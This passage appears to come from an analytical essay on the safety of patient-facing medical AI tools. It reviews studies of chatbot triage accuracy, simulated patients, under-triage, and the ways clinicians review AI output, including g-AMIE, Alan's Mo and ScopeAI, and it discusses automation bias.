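The obvious substitute is to give the model a written case and check its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared this kind of test with what happens when people use the same models. They gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten, and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked.

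The models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using those models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the group that used its own sources. People did worse with the models than the models did alone because they left out details, misread replies or picked the wrong suggestion from several.

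The results for choosing what to do next are less striking but matter more for safety. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, again no better than the control group. Even on their own, the models often named the condition but got the urgency wrong.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and people who are really ill may be more careful or more frightened. All three models are now several generations old. They already had nearly all the knowledge they needed, so a better-informed model would not remove the main problem, but one that conducts the conversation better might. General chatbots largely let the user decide what to mention, whereas AMIE leads the interview. Patwardhan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, cites a study called SymptomAI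 in which active interviewing produced more accurate lists of diagnoses than chats that the user steered. So the 34.5% figure probably understates what a good pre-visit tool can achieve. Interviewing helps less with the second half of the exchange, when the patient has to understand the reply and act on it.

### Tests with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also found that simulated patients did not predict these failures. A simulated patient is usually another LLM that testers give a description of the case. It has all the facts, answers the tool's questions, and doesn't stop taking its medication after the conversation, as a real patient might. Tests with simulated patients can therefore identify tools that will very likely fail with real patients, but they can't rule out failure in the tools that pass.

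Better simulators can narrow the gap between simulated and real patients. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found wide variation in how people communicate and express emotion. They then built a simulator that controls the medical facts separately from the patient's emotional state, strategy and communication style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, close to chance. The researchers also used five simulated personalities and 1,164 clinician-graded cases to test how well four LLMs judged urgency, and found that communication style alone could significantly change the result. A tool might therefore be safe for an articulate patient and unsafe for a terse or anxious one with the same illness,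 and average results from cooperative patients would not show the difference.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, tried to make an LLM triage chatbot more predictable by basing it on 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association handbook. One component picks the flowchart that fits the complaint, another decides whether the patient's reply means yes or no, and a third puts the next question into plain words. The components run on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers did not test a newer one.

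The journal *Nature Health* published the study in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* reports that, in more than 30,000 simulated interactions, the chatbot chose the correct flowchart about 84% of the time and followed it with over 99% accuracy. The 99% figure applies to single steps. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues report 99.1% accuracy over 37,200 synthetic replies, and they count it as acceptable when the chatbot is unsure and asks again. If the errors are independent, a patient who answers ten questions has about a 91% chance of getting through all of them without an error. The patient also has to be on the right flowchart, although a neighbouring one may lead to the same advice. The researchers tested the choice of flowchart and the steps through it, but not whether the final recommendation was right for the patient.

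In the experiment, the system's accuracy also depended on who played the patient. It chose the right flowchart 90.6% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the opening complaints, but 79.6% of the time when Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite described the same conditions. Real patients differ from each other a good deal more than these two LLMs do.

Patwardhan, of the health technology company Verily, tested its Personal Health Assistant before any trial with patients. The assistant runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, a small model released in March 2026. It interviews the user and recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. The researchers generated cases from a nurses' handbook of telephone triage, and an LLM played each patient over several turns. Up to five physicians judged each case without seeing the assistant's answer. Their most common judgement became the standard, and ties went to the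 more urgent option. This produced a usable standard for 770 of the 772 cases.

Verily had set its criteria in advance. To pass, the whole 95% interval had to lie below the limit.

| Error | Cases | Rate (95% interval) | Limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Urgent case directed to less urgent care | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6–9.8%) | 5% |
| Non-urgent case directed to self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2–23.2%) | 15% |
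| Case directed to more urgent care than needed | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0–14.7%) | 30% |

The assistant failed both tests for under-triage. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's failures, so this result is more credible than most figures from developers. The limits are partly guesswork. Patwardhan notes that there is no consensus on acceptable error rates for remote advice to adults, and the 5% limit was based partly on guidance on trauma care.

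Most of the errors were in cases where physicians disagreed. All five reviewers agreed on 312 of the urgent cases, and the assistant under-triaged only three of those. Of the other 94, it under-triaged 25, more than a quarter. A competent physician would also have made some of these errors. But these are also the cases where a patient most needs someone to examine her, and where a clinician checking the assistant would have the most errors to catch.

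More than half of Verily's cases were urgent by design, whereas most cases in ordinary use are not. If 5 users in 100 have an urgent problem and the assistant under-triages 6.9% of those, it makes this error in about one conversation in 290. At that rate, there is about a 70% chance that no urgent case would be under-triaged in 100 conversations, so a tool that makes this many errors could easily have a clean record like AMIE's. The share of urgent cases in Boston was probably lower still, because staff had already ruled out emergencies. The study covers one fixed version of the assistant, so a larger or later model could do better or worse.

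### Under-triage by consumer chatbots

Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, which is the best-known figure on under-triage. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 variants in January 2026, when the service used a version of GPT-5-mini.

That percentage represents 33 of 64 responses, all about two conditions. In the first, an asthma attack that had not settled after four uses of an inhaler, the chatbot recommended less than emergency care in 28 of 32 responses. In the second, diabetic ketoacidosis, it did so in 5 of 32. The researchers also tested four classic emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. It seems to recognise emergencies with unmistakable signs but have trouble with ones that are still developing. Several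 of its explanations in the asthma case gave false reassurance by pointing out that the patient could still speak in full sentences, which was true but a poor guide to the next few hours.

When patients could safely have stayed at home, the same chatbot recommended more care than they needed in 65% of responses, and in 95% when the case contained no measurements or test results.

Another of its failures worries me more than the 52%.

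ChatGPT Health can display a crisis message to people with suicidal thoughts. In tests of a case about a patient who had identified a suicide method, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, but in none when the same case also included vital signs and laboratory results. A safeguard is difficult to rely on if irrelevant information can switch it off, and a clinic that tested only the simpler version of the case would not discover the problem.

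Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned what the 52% measures. The original test did not let the chatbot ask questions and required it to choose one of four letters, ranging from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), with C meaning "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". The researchers gave the original cases to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four written cases behind the headline figure, these models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and allowed an answer in prose, and 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter.

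Every prose answer counted as a failure was one the graders had scored as C, meaning care within 24 to 48 hours. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high. The scale has no option for "today", so the graders had to score this advice as C. A physician who reviewed a sample of 23 answers considered 20 safe. The researchers had claimed in an earlier version that natural conversation corrects triage failures, but they withdrew the claim when the fuller experiment contradicted it.

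Their criticism of the 52% figure is convincing. The figure rests on too few conditions, and changes too much with the format, to serve as an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. However, they did not test ChatGPT Health, and their defence of the prose answers depends on what the patient does. They found that 60% of all the prose answers made the advice to seek urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report, and they argue that a real conversation would continue from there. It would, but Bean and colleagues' participants lost most of the benefit of a correct model in that kind of exchange. "Go now if your ketones are above this level" is safe advice only if the patient owns a meter, uses it correctly and comes back with the number.

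Mental health may need separate tests, since AMIE's study excluded such complaints. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used messages that contained every fact needed to judge urgency, which makes the task easier than a real conversation. The chatbots still underestimated the urgency of emergencies 23 times, each time reporting high confidence. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all ratings, so their stated confidence was as uninformative as AMIE's.

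### Replies that an AI drafts

Many patients read text written by an AI without ever chatting with one, because health systems use LLMs to draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. A clinician can edit or discard the draft. No study seems to have measured how often these replies harm patients, and the closest evidence is on errors in the drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automated error checker to drafts for 1,570 messages. The 132 drafts that clinicians had used contained an average of 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the 1,438 they had not used.

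Clinicians evidently rejected many of the bad drafts. The errors that were rarer in the drafts they used were conspicuous ones, such as the wrong patient's name or an unanswered question. A few subtler errors were slightly more common in those drafts, including failure to direct the patient to more urgent care. That error was more common by 1.1 percentage points, which among 132 drafts means one or two messages, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, the pattern fits the problem with omissions, since a missing warning is harder to notice than a wrong name.

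### What the tool should be compared with

A perfect conversation, in which the tool asks every necessary question and the patient understands every answer, is a useful standard for finding faults. An error rate of 6.9% sounds alarming by that standard, but clinicians fall short of it too, so it can't settle whether a clinic should use a tool.

In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared software's recommendations with physicians' decisions in 461 visits to a virtual urgent-care clinic run with Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. K Health's software asks the patient about 25 questions and gives its recommendations to a physician, who then sees the patient by video. Experienced physicians rated 2.8% of the software's initial recommendations as potentially harmful, against 4.6% of the treating physicians'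 final decisions. Examples included failing to send a patient with a suspected object in the eye to an emergency department, and prescribing a drug despite a known allergy.

The result makes it hard to treat usual care as harmless, but it is weak evidence that the software is safer. The intervals overlap (1.4–5.2% and 2.9–7.3%), the graders knew which recommendation came from the software, and K Health funded the study and supplied some of the graders. Nobody followed the patients to see who came to harm. The researchers also excluded 133 of 639 visits with complete records because the software had low confidence about whether the patient needed an emergency department and withheld its recommendations. Verily's assistant made most of its urgent errors in doubtful cases, so excluding such cases could make any tool look safer than it is. The physicians did better when patients changed their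 story between the chat and the video call. Most importantly, K Health's system at the time combined older machine-learning models with written rules. The study did not test an LLM, so its figures can't be applied to AMIE or to a newer service.

Some defenders of AI tools prefer to compare them with no care at all. *First, do NOHARM* found that a hypothetical policy of doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. This is a fair point in the tools' favour for someone who can't get an appointment for weeks, although even that person could search the web or phone a friend. Bean and colleagues' control group had such sources and did as well as the people with chatbots. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on that study and the test of ChatGPT Health, argues that real-world triage is the test that matters and that clinicians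 currently do better at it.

A patient who has a pre-visit chat already has an appointment. Without the chat, she would have the same appointment, perhaps with a form to fill in, so the chat's net harm is the harm it adds minus the harm it prevents. This changes how to count under-triage. Suppose the woman with the cough becomes breathless two days after booking. Without the chat, nobody at the clinic would ask about it until the visit. If the tool asks and sends her to an emergency department, it prevents harm. If it misses the danger but she would have waited anyway, it makes little difference. It does harm if she was about to seek help and the chat persuades her not to.

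Researchers would therefore need to estimate what patients would have done without the chat, which requires a large randomized comparison. If one patient in 1,000 suffers serious harm between booking and visit under usual care, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a tool had doubled the rate. Health systems that already use such tools could collect much of the data from their own records by counting emergency visits, cancelled appointments and stopped medicines in the days after each chat.

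## What a clinician's oversight consists of

Even a good tool will make some errors, so supervised use also depends on a clinician checking the result and catching them. Developers often call this check a "human in the loop". The phrase can mean at least five arrangements, which differ in what the clinician can still prevent.

| Arrangement | Who acts, and when | What they see | What they can still change |
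|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | A physician, during the conversation | Each message as it appears | The rest of the chat, and any error before the patient leaves |
| Review before release | A physician, after the interview but before the patient gets any advice | The transcript, a draft note and a draft message | All of the advice, but not the interview |
| Review soon after release | A physician, minutes after the patient has read a reply | The reply and the conversation around it | Later replies; the physician can also withdraw or correct the earlier one |
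| Sampled review | An auditor or senior clinician, usually days or weeks later | The records of a share of cases | Mostly the tool or its rules, for later patients |
| Hand-over when the AI asks | A nurse or physician, once the software flags a case | What the software passes on | The rest of that case, and nothing in cases without a flag |

Suppose the tool generates a message wrongly telling the woman with the three-week cough that daily ibuprofen is safe with her blood-pressure tablet. A physician who reviews the message before release can delete the sentence before the patient reads it. A live supervisor can correct it before the patient leaves the chat. If the review comes a few minutes after release, she may already have taken a dose, though a single dose is unlikely to hurt her. Under sampled review, she may take ibuprofen for weeks before anyone reads the transcript, if anyone does.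 If a clinician joins only when the software flags uncertainty, a fluent false statement may well go unflagged.

The order changes when the error is an omission. If the tool never asks whether she has coughed up blood, a live supervisor can ask her, as one of the Boston supervisors asked another patient about symptoms to rule out an emergency. A physician who reads the transcript the next morning has to notice that the question is missing and then contact her.

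Strictly speaking, only review before release puts a human in the loop, because a person must act before the advice takes effect. Live supervision and prompt review put a human on the loop, meaning the AI acts while a person monitors it and can step in. Sampled review gives the individual patient hardly any protection.

### Live supervision, samples and hand-overs

Live supervision takes the most time. In Brodeur and colleagues' Boston study, an internist stayed on a video call throughout each chat. The researchers began with a pilot of ten patients, then paused recruitment to check from the data and transcripts that the supervision worked. The supervisors later said they mostly observed, once they had helped patients with log-ins, microphones and screen-sharing. A clinic that supervised every chat this way would need more physician time than it did without the AI, so the arrangement suits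 a trial better than a routine service.

Reviewing a sample of conversations takes little time, and medicine already uses this kind of check. Vedadi and colleagues note that the written agreements between physicians and nurse practitioners or physician assistants can include audits of charts or prescriptions. But a small sample is a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain 50 errors, a clinic reads a random 5% of the transcripts, and its reviewers notice half of the errors in the transcripts they read. Each error then has a 2.5% chance of being found. The clinic has a 0.975⁵⁰, or about 28%, chance of finding none of the 50. If only two of the errors are dangerous, it has a 95% chance of missing both. Over time, the clinic could still find frequent errors, such as the tool often failing to ask about medicines, and the developer could fix them for later patients.

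In a hand-over arrangement, clinicians spend time only on the cases the software passes to them. Hippocratic AI makes patient-facing agents for tasks such as reminding people to take their medicines and following up after a hospital stay. A separate safety model monitors each dialogue, and the agents can hand over to nurses. In India, the WhatsApp chatbot ASHABot answers community health workers' questions and passes those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a consensus answer.

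This arrangement is weakest when the AI makes an error without showing any doubt. In Boston, AMIE's confidence did not reliably indicate its accuracy, so a rule to call a clinician only when AMIE was unsure would have missed many wrong lists of possible diagnoses. Hippocratic AI reduces this risk by not letting its agents diagnose, but a tool like AMIE can't do the same because its purpose is diagnosis.

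A service can combine these arrangements. In Boston, a supervisor watched the chat live, and the treating clinician could read the transcript afterwards. A service can also move from one arrangement to another, as Utah does with its phased review of AI prescription renewals.

### How g-AMIE prepares a case for review

Google designed g-AMIE so that a clinician reviews its medical advice before the patient receives it. The system divides the work among three components, which the developers call agents. All three run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an LLM older than those in the Boston study.

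The dialogue agent interviews the patient much as AMIE does, but it has no phase for presenting an assessment. It moves on from the broad history when it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis or reaches a turn limit. At the end, it explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

The guardrail agent checks each reply for individualized medical advice. The dialogue agent already has instructions to avoid such advice, but a worried patient may press for a diagnosis, and a model tuned to be helpful may supply one. The guardrail agent uses a definition of individualized advice and many examples, which the developers refined using older AMIE dialogues that medical students had labelled. If it detects advice, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts per turn because the patient is waiting.

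After the interview, the note agent writes the SOAP note part by part and drafts the message to the patient last. Physicians told the researchers that they gather facts before interpreting them, and this order follows that practice.

The physician reviews all this on a screen the developers call the clinician cockpit. A designer drafted it based on interviews with 10 outpatient physicians, according to Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript and a standard message that offers a follow-up consultation instead.

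### The simulation with 60 scenarios

Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with clinicians who also had to withhold individualized advice and write a note and a draft message. They chose 30 conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently and 30 that it doesn't. Patient actors played each of the 60 scenarios once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. A more experienced physician then reviewed each case on the screen without knowing who had conducted the interview. Finally, other physicians graded the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

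g-AMIE withheld individualized advice in 90% of cases. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did so in 91.7%, and the early-career physicians in 71.7%. In g-AMIE's other six cases the breaches were doubtful, and no reply definitely contained advice. But only one evaluator judged each case, and the boundary is hard to draw. When three raters had earlier labelled 1,309 turns of older AMIE dialogues, they agreed on 80%. In one simulated chat, a patient gave a blood-pressure reading, and g-AMIE answered that a more detailed log would be helpful, "but for now, that's fine". This may only have meant that the log could wait, but a patient could easily take it to mean that the reading was fine.

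g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician would not ask about all of them. Still, g-AMIE's interviews left more than a third of them out, and a reviewer who has only the transcript cannot fill such a gap by editing.

The notes also contained false statements, at a rate of 12.5% for g-AMIE and 21% and 14.3% for the clinicians. One of g-AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then described gallbladder inflammation as less likely. The researchers read through the edits and found that the reviewing physicians consistently corrected such errors.

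Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study, so this comparison wasn't randomized. The saving over an ordinary visit could be smaller, because typing is a slow way to consult. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

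Vedadi and colleagues' design lets a patient chat without a physician being available, and they argue that this removes a bottleneck. But someone still has to read every case, so reviewing hours still limit the number of patients.

### What the physicians' edits achieved

The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. But the independent evaluators thought the reviewer's decision was right in only half of the cases, and in 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately.

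The edits also rarely improved the diagnosis. Across g-AMIE's 60 cases, it improved in four (6.7%), got worse in 13 (21.7%) and stayed equally good in 43. Reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis more often in the clinicians' cases, in 20% of those handled by early-career physicians and 16.7% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

This result has several possible explanations besides the check being useless. One is that there was little to improve. An automatic grader found the correct condition at the top of g-AMIE's list in 81.7% of cases, and changing a list that is already right can only make it worse. The early-career physicians had the correct condition at the top in 53.3%, which left their reviewers much more to correct.

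The reviewers also had other aims when they edited. They often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for instance by removing its reasons for the differential diagnosis, and they added advice to seek more urgent care. A grade for diagnostic quality does not reflect a clearer warning about when to go to hospital. Editing improved the follow-up recommendations but worsened the choice of tests. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they and the evaluators may have disagreed about what a good note contains.

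The design seems to add a further difficulty, because the reviewer worked from the same conversation as g-AMIE and couldn't question or examine the patient. In interviews afterwards, reviewers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate care. A second reader can catch a contradiction between the note and the transcript, but a better diagnosis often needs a fact that neither contains. For the woman with the cough, a physician might learn more by asking one question about her weight than by spending ten minutes on the note.

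The simulation therefore provides some evidence that review can catch false statements and add warnings, but none that a physician's approval makes the diagnosis more accurate.

### A simple model of the errors that remain

A clinic can estimate how much its check achieves with a short formula:

*R* = *E* × (1 − *s* × *c*) + *I*

Here *R* is the number of errors that reach the patient, *E* is the number of errors the tool makes, *s* is the share of conversations that someone reviews, *c* is the chance that a reviewer notices and corrects an error, and *I* is the number of errors that reviewers introduce.

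In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations with 50 errors, reviewers look at 73% of the conversations, correct half of the errors in them and introduce none. The number of errors that remain is *R* = 50 × (1 − 0.73 × 0.5) = 31.75, or about 32.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---:|---|
| Errors in 1,000 conversations | 50 | Assumed |
| Share reviewed | 73% | Observed in Boston, in 44 of 60 clinician surveys |
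| Chance of noticing and correcting | 50% | Assumed |
| New errors from reviewers | 0 | Assumed |

The number of errors that remain depends heavily on how many conversations reviewers read and how many errors they correct. If they read every conversation but correct only half of the errors, 25 remain. If they read 73% of conversations and correct 90% of the errors in them, 17 remain. Even perfect reviewers who read 73% would leave about 14, all in the conversations nobody read.

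New errors can undo much of the benefit. If reviewers introduce one error in every 100 conversations they review, they add about seven, and the total rises from 32 to 39. With these inputs, review removes 25 errors per 1,000 conversations reviewed on average, so it does more harm than good if reviewers introduce more than 25. If the tool improves and makes 10 errors per 1,000 conversations instead of 50, review removes only five per 1,000, and reviewers who introduce six would do more harm than good. Reviewers therefore need to be more careful as the tool improves. The simulation fits this pattern, since edits helped the clinicians' diagnoses, which were weaker, more often than g-AMIE's, although a worse grade for a diagnosis is not the same as an error that harms someone.

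The formula gives a wrong birthday and a missed heart attack equal weight, so a clinic would do better to count serious errors separately. It also assumes that errors are as common in unread conversations as in those that are read. With hand-over on request, *s* has to be the share of *errors* that fall in the flagged conversations. If the software flags 20% of conversations and picks them no better than chance, the flagged conversations contain only 10 of the 50 errors. If clinicians correct half of those, 45 errors remain.

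Two checks in a row should catch more errors than one. If a live supervisor corrects half of the 50 errors and the treating clinician's review then works as in the first example, about 16 remain. But this assumes that the clinician is as likely to catch an error the supervisor missed as any other error. If both overlook omissions for the same reason, the second check adds much less.

The formula also applies most directly when a clinician reviews the AI's output before it reaches the patient. In Boston, every error in the chat had already reached the patient by the time the treating clinician opened the transcript.

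### Mo and the 15-minute review

Alan, a French health insurer, lets its members chat with physicians through an app. In 2024 it added Mo, an LLM tool that can answer patients' questions before a physician does. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how general practitioners oversee Mo.

Patients choose between starting with Mo and waiting for a physician. If they choose Mo, they receive its replies at once, including medical recommendations. A general practitioner then has 15 minutes to rate each reply. The lowest of the four ratings hides the reply from the patient, and the practitioner must then take over. The practitioner can also stop Mo at any time, and it does not rejoin the conversation. Afterwards, the practitioner reviews the whole exchange and writes to the patient to confirm the advice, add to it or answer questions.

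Over three weeks in September and October 2024, 1,566 conversations began while Mo was active. Mo classed 640 of them as out of scope because they concerned insurance or paperwork or showed signs of mental distress. Alan then offered Mo to a random half of the remaining patients (474 people). Of these, 340 accepted and 298 completed the conversation.

The practitioners rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 replies poor and hid three. They judged 95% of the completed conversations good or excellent and none dangerous overall, though they flagged potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than the control group (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5), but patients rated only a fifth of the eligible conversations.

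The check caught the errors in the three hidden replies, but nobody knows how many others it missed. The practitioners who supervised Mo also graded it, so if one of them overlooked a wrong dose, the conversation would have counted as good. *c* therefore can't be estimated from the study. It could have been if other physicians had graded the same conversations without seeing the first ratings. An outside assessment is also desirable because five of the six researchers work for Alan and receive stock options.

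The time limit also doesn't ensure that anyone steps in while the patient is still chatting. In the group offered Mo, replies typically arrived within about 12 seconds, patients typically answered in about a minute, and Mo sent roughly four replies per conversation. At that pace, a patient could finish the conversation in about six minutes, well before the practitioner had to rate the first reply, though practitioners may often have been faster than the rule required. The message at the end is probably the more dependable safeguard, because a physician has to contact every patient and can correct the advice soon after the patient has read it.

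### Clinics where a doctor signs the AI's plan

Some companies already use review before release with real patients. Akido, a Californian company formerly called Akido Labs, runs clinics and street-medicine teams using a system called ScopeAI. A medical assistant or community health worker meets the patient and asks the questions that ScopeAI suggests. The software adapts its questions to the conversation, then generates a report with a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and a log of the reasons, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*. A licensed provider approves every recommendation, and one provider can oversee a whole team of assistants. The recommendations can include medication, according to LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier*. In July 2026 the company announced that it was expanding ScopeAI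 across 100 clinics, virtual care and field services, according to Pennic's *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* (2026). Akido says these services reach one million patients.

In eastern Saudi Arabia, the Shanghai company Synyi AI has piloted a clinic with a virtual doctor called Dr. Hua. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet, and human assistants help collect data such as cardiograms and X-rays. OODA Loop's *Chinese startup trials first AI doctor clinic in Saudi Arabia* reports that the software proposes a treatment plan and a doctor signs it without seeing the patient. Doctors are on hand for emergencies. The Decoder's *A Tencent-backed startup has brought an AI doctor to the clinic* reports that the pilot covers about 30 respiratory conditions, including asthma and sore throats, and that the company wants to use data from the pilot to seek Saudi approval.

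Neither company seems to have published results for these clinics' patients. Synyi AI claims an error rate below 0.3%, but Gulf News' *Inside Saudi Arabia’s AI doctor clinic* attributes the figure to internal testing, and OODA Loop places that testing before the current trial. The figure also covers only the software, so it doesn't measure how well the doctors check its plans. Useful results would include how often doctors change or reject a plan, how long they spend reviewing each one and what happens to the patients.

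Having a health worker sit with the patient is an advantage over a text chat at home, because the worker can see that someone is grey and short of breath and can take a measurement. But everything the signing doctor knows about the patient comes from that worker and the software. K Health's physicians, by contrast, speak with the patient by video after the AI's interview, so they can ask about whatever it left out.

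The harder problem is that the physician may have little time to review each plan. Suppose one physician signs plans for four assistants, each of whom sees three patients an hour. That leaves five minutes per plan, with no allowance for phone calls or difficult cases. Spending less time on each patient lets the service treat more people, but it also makes the physician less likely to notice an error. Reviewers may also become too trusting when nearly every plan looks right. Where doctors are scarce, this arrangement can still be worth the risk for patients who would otherwise get no care. Whether it is depends on the error rates, and the companies are the ones in a position to collect them.

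### The comparison with a trainee

Physicians have long been responsible for conversations they did not conduct. A resident or physician assistant takes the history, proposes a plan and presents it to a senior colleague, who may not see the patient. Defenders of supervised AI say the AI fills the same role as the resident or assistant. The Boston clinicians compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, and the supervisors put the tool at about the level of a resident.

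The simulation offers this comparison some support. Reviewers rated the experience of overseeing g-AMIE as fair or better in 80% of cases, compared with 65% for the early-career physicians and 75% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. g-AMIE was also better than the early-career physicians at following the rule against giving advice. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading much into these results, since the clinicians had no training for the task and were used to working differently. Physicians usually learn to link the history to a diagnosis and to tell the patient what they think.

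The comparison is vague as a safety standard, though, because supervision of people varies. A company that promises to supervise its AI "like a physician assistant" has not specified how many cases anyone will read. At the Boston clinic alone, an attending physician had to oversee the final plan of every resident in the study, while nurse practitioners worked without direct oversight. Elsewhere, a physician may co-sign each prescription or only audit some charts.

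A supervisor can also follow up with a trainee in ways that a reviewer can't with g-AMIE's note. If the resident reports that the woman has a dry cough, the supervisor can ask how she looked and whether she seemed worried, and can send the resident back to ask about her weight. Over several months the supervisor learns that this resident is careful with medicines but tends to miss depression, and checks accordingly. A physician could also learn an AI tool's weaknesses, but that knowledge may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model, as AMIE's researchers did halfway through their study.

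Supervision also teaches. A resident who hears that she forgot to ask about new tablets will probably ask the next patient. When a physician corrects the same omission in an AI's note, the tool doesn't change unless the developer collects the correction and acts on it. Until then, the gap affects every clinic that uses the same version. Each reviewing physician sees only a few of the cases, so overseeing the tool, unlike supervising a single resident, requires someone to pool the corrections from all of those clinics to discover that they have a common cause.

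## When clinicians rely on the tool too much or too little

A clinician who checks an AI tool's work can accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Supervision is supposed to prevent the first mistake, and most experiments look for that one. But clinics that teach staff to be suspicious of the tool may lead them to reject more correct advice, which can also harm patients.

### What agreement rates leave out

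Reliance is what a clinician does with the tool's output, while trust is her attitude towards the tool. A clinician with a full waiting room may sign a draft she has doubts about, or follow the tool because she fears blame if she overrides it. A colleague who admires the tool may still read every line. Surveys of trust are therefore weak evidence of how carefully clinicians check the tool's output.

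Clinicians rely on the tool appropriately when they follow it where it is right and override it where it is wrong. A service can easily count how often clinicians accept the tool's output, but this agreement rate doesn't show how well they check it.

| | Clinician follows the tool | Clinician overrides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (90 cases) | Appropriate reliance (A: 90, B: 80) | Under-reliance (A: 0, B: 10) |
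| Tool is wrong (10 cases) | Over-reliance (A: 0, B: 10) | Appropriate reliance (A: 10, B: 0) |

Both clinicians follow 90 of the tool's 100 recommendations, an agreement rate of 90%. But A makes no mistakes, while B makes 20, twice as many as if she had signed everything unread. Telling them apart requires an independent check of which recommendations were right. Real cases are messier, since a clinician can follow advice in part or replace a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one.

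Over-reliance can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Suppose the AI's summary records that the woman with the three-week cough takes no medicines, but the transcript beside it shows that she takes a new blood-pressure tablet. A clinician who can see both but relies on the summary shows automation bias. If the tool never asked about medicines, the clinician may form the same false belief, but this is not automation bias because nothing on her screen contradicts it.

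Automation bias differs from anchoring because anchoring can start from the clinician's own first idea as easily as from the tool's output. Loss of skill develops more slowly and leaves clinicians less able to work without the tool. After two years of reading AI-written histories, a clinician might forget to ask about new medicines when the software is down.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

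Researchers can test how well clinicians review AI drafts by planting errors and counting how many the clinicians find. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician edited AI-drafted replies to 18 invented patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a serious error.

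Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis to a stomach bug. ChatGPT Health sometimes under-triaged the same emergency.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the physicians, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Although only one physician corrected all four errors, 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

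These results suggest that a clinic shouldn't assume its reviewers will notice half of the errors, the rate used in the earlier example of 50 errors in 1,000 conversations. If reviewers read every conversation but caught only 35% of the errors, 32 or 33 would remain instead of 25. Two of the errors that physicians missed could have killed someone. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed the problem in the ketoacidosis draft, which gave general advice about stomach viruses and contained no obviously false sentence. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, likewise reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

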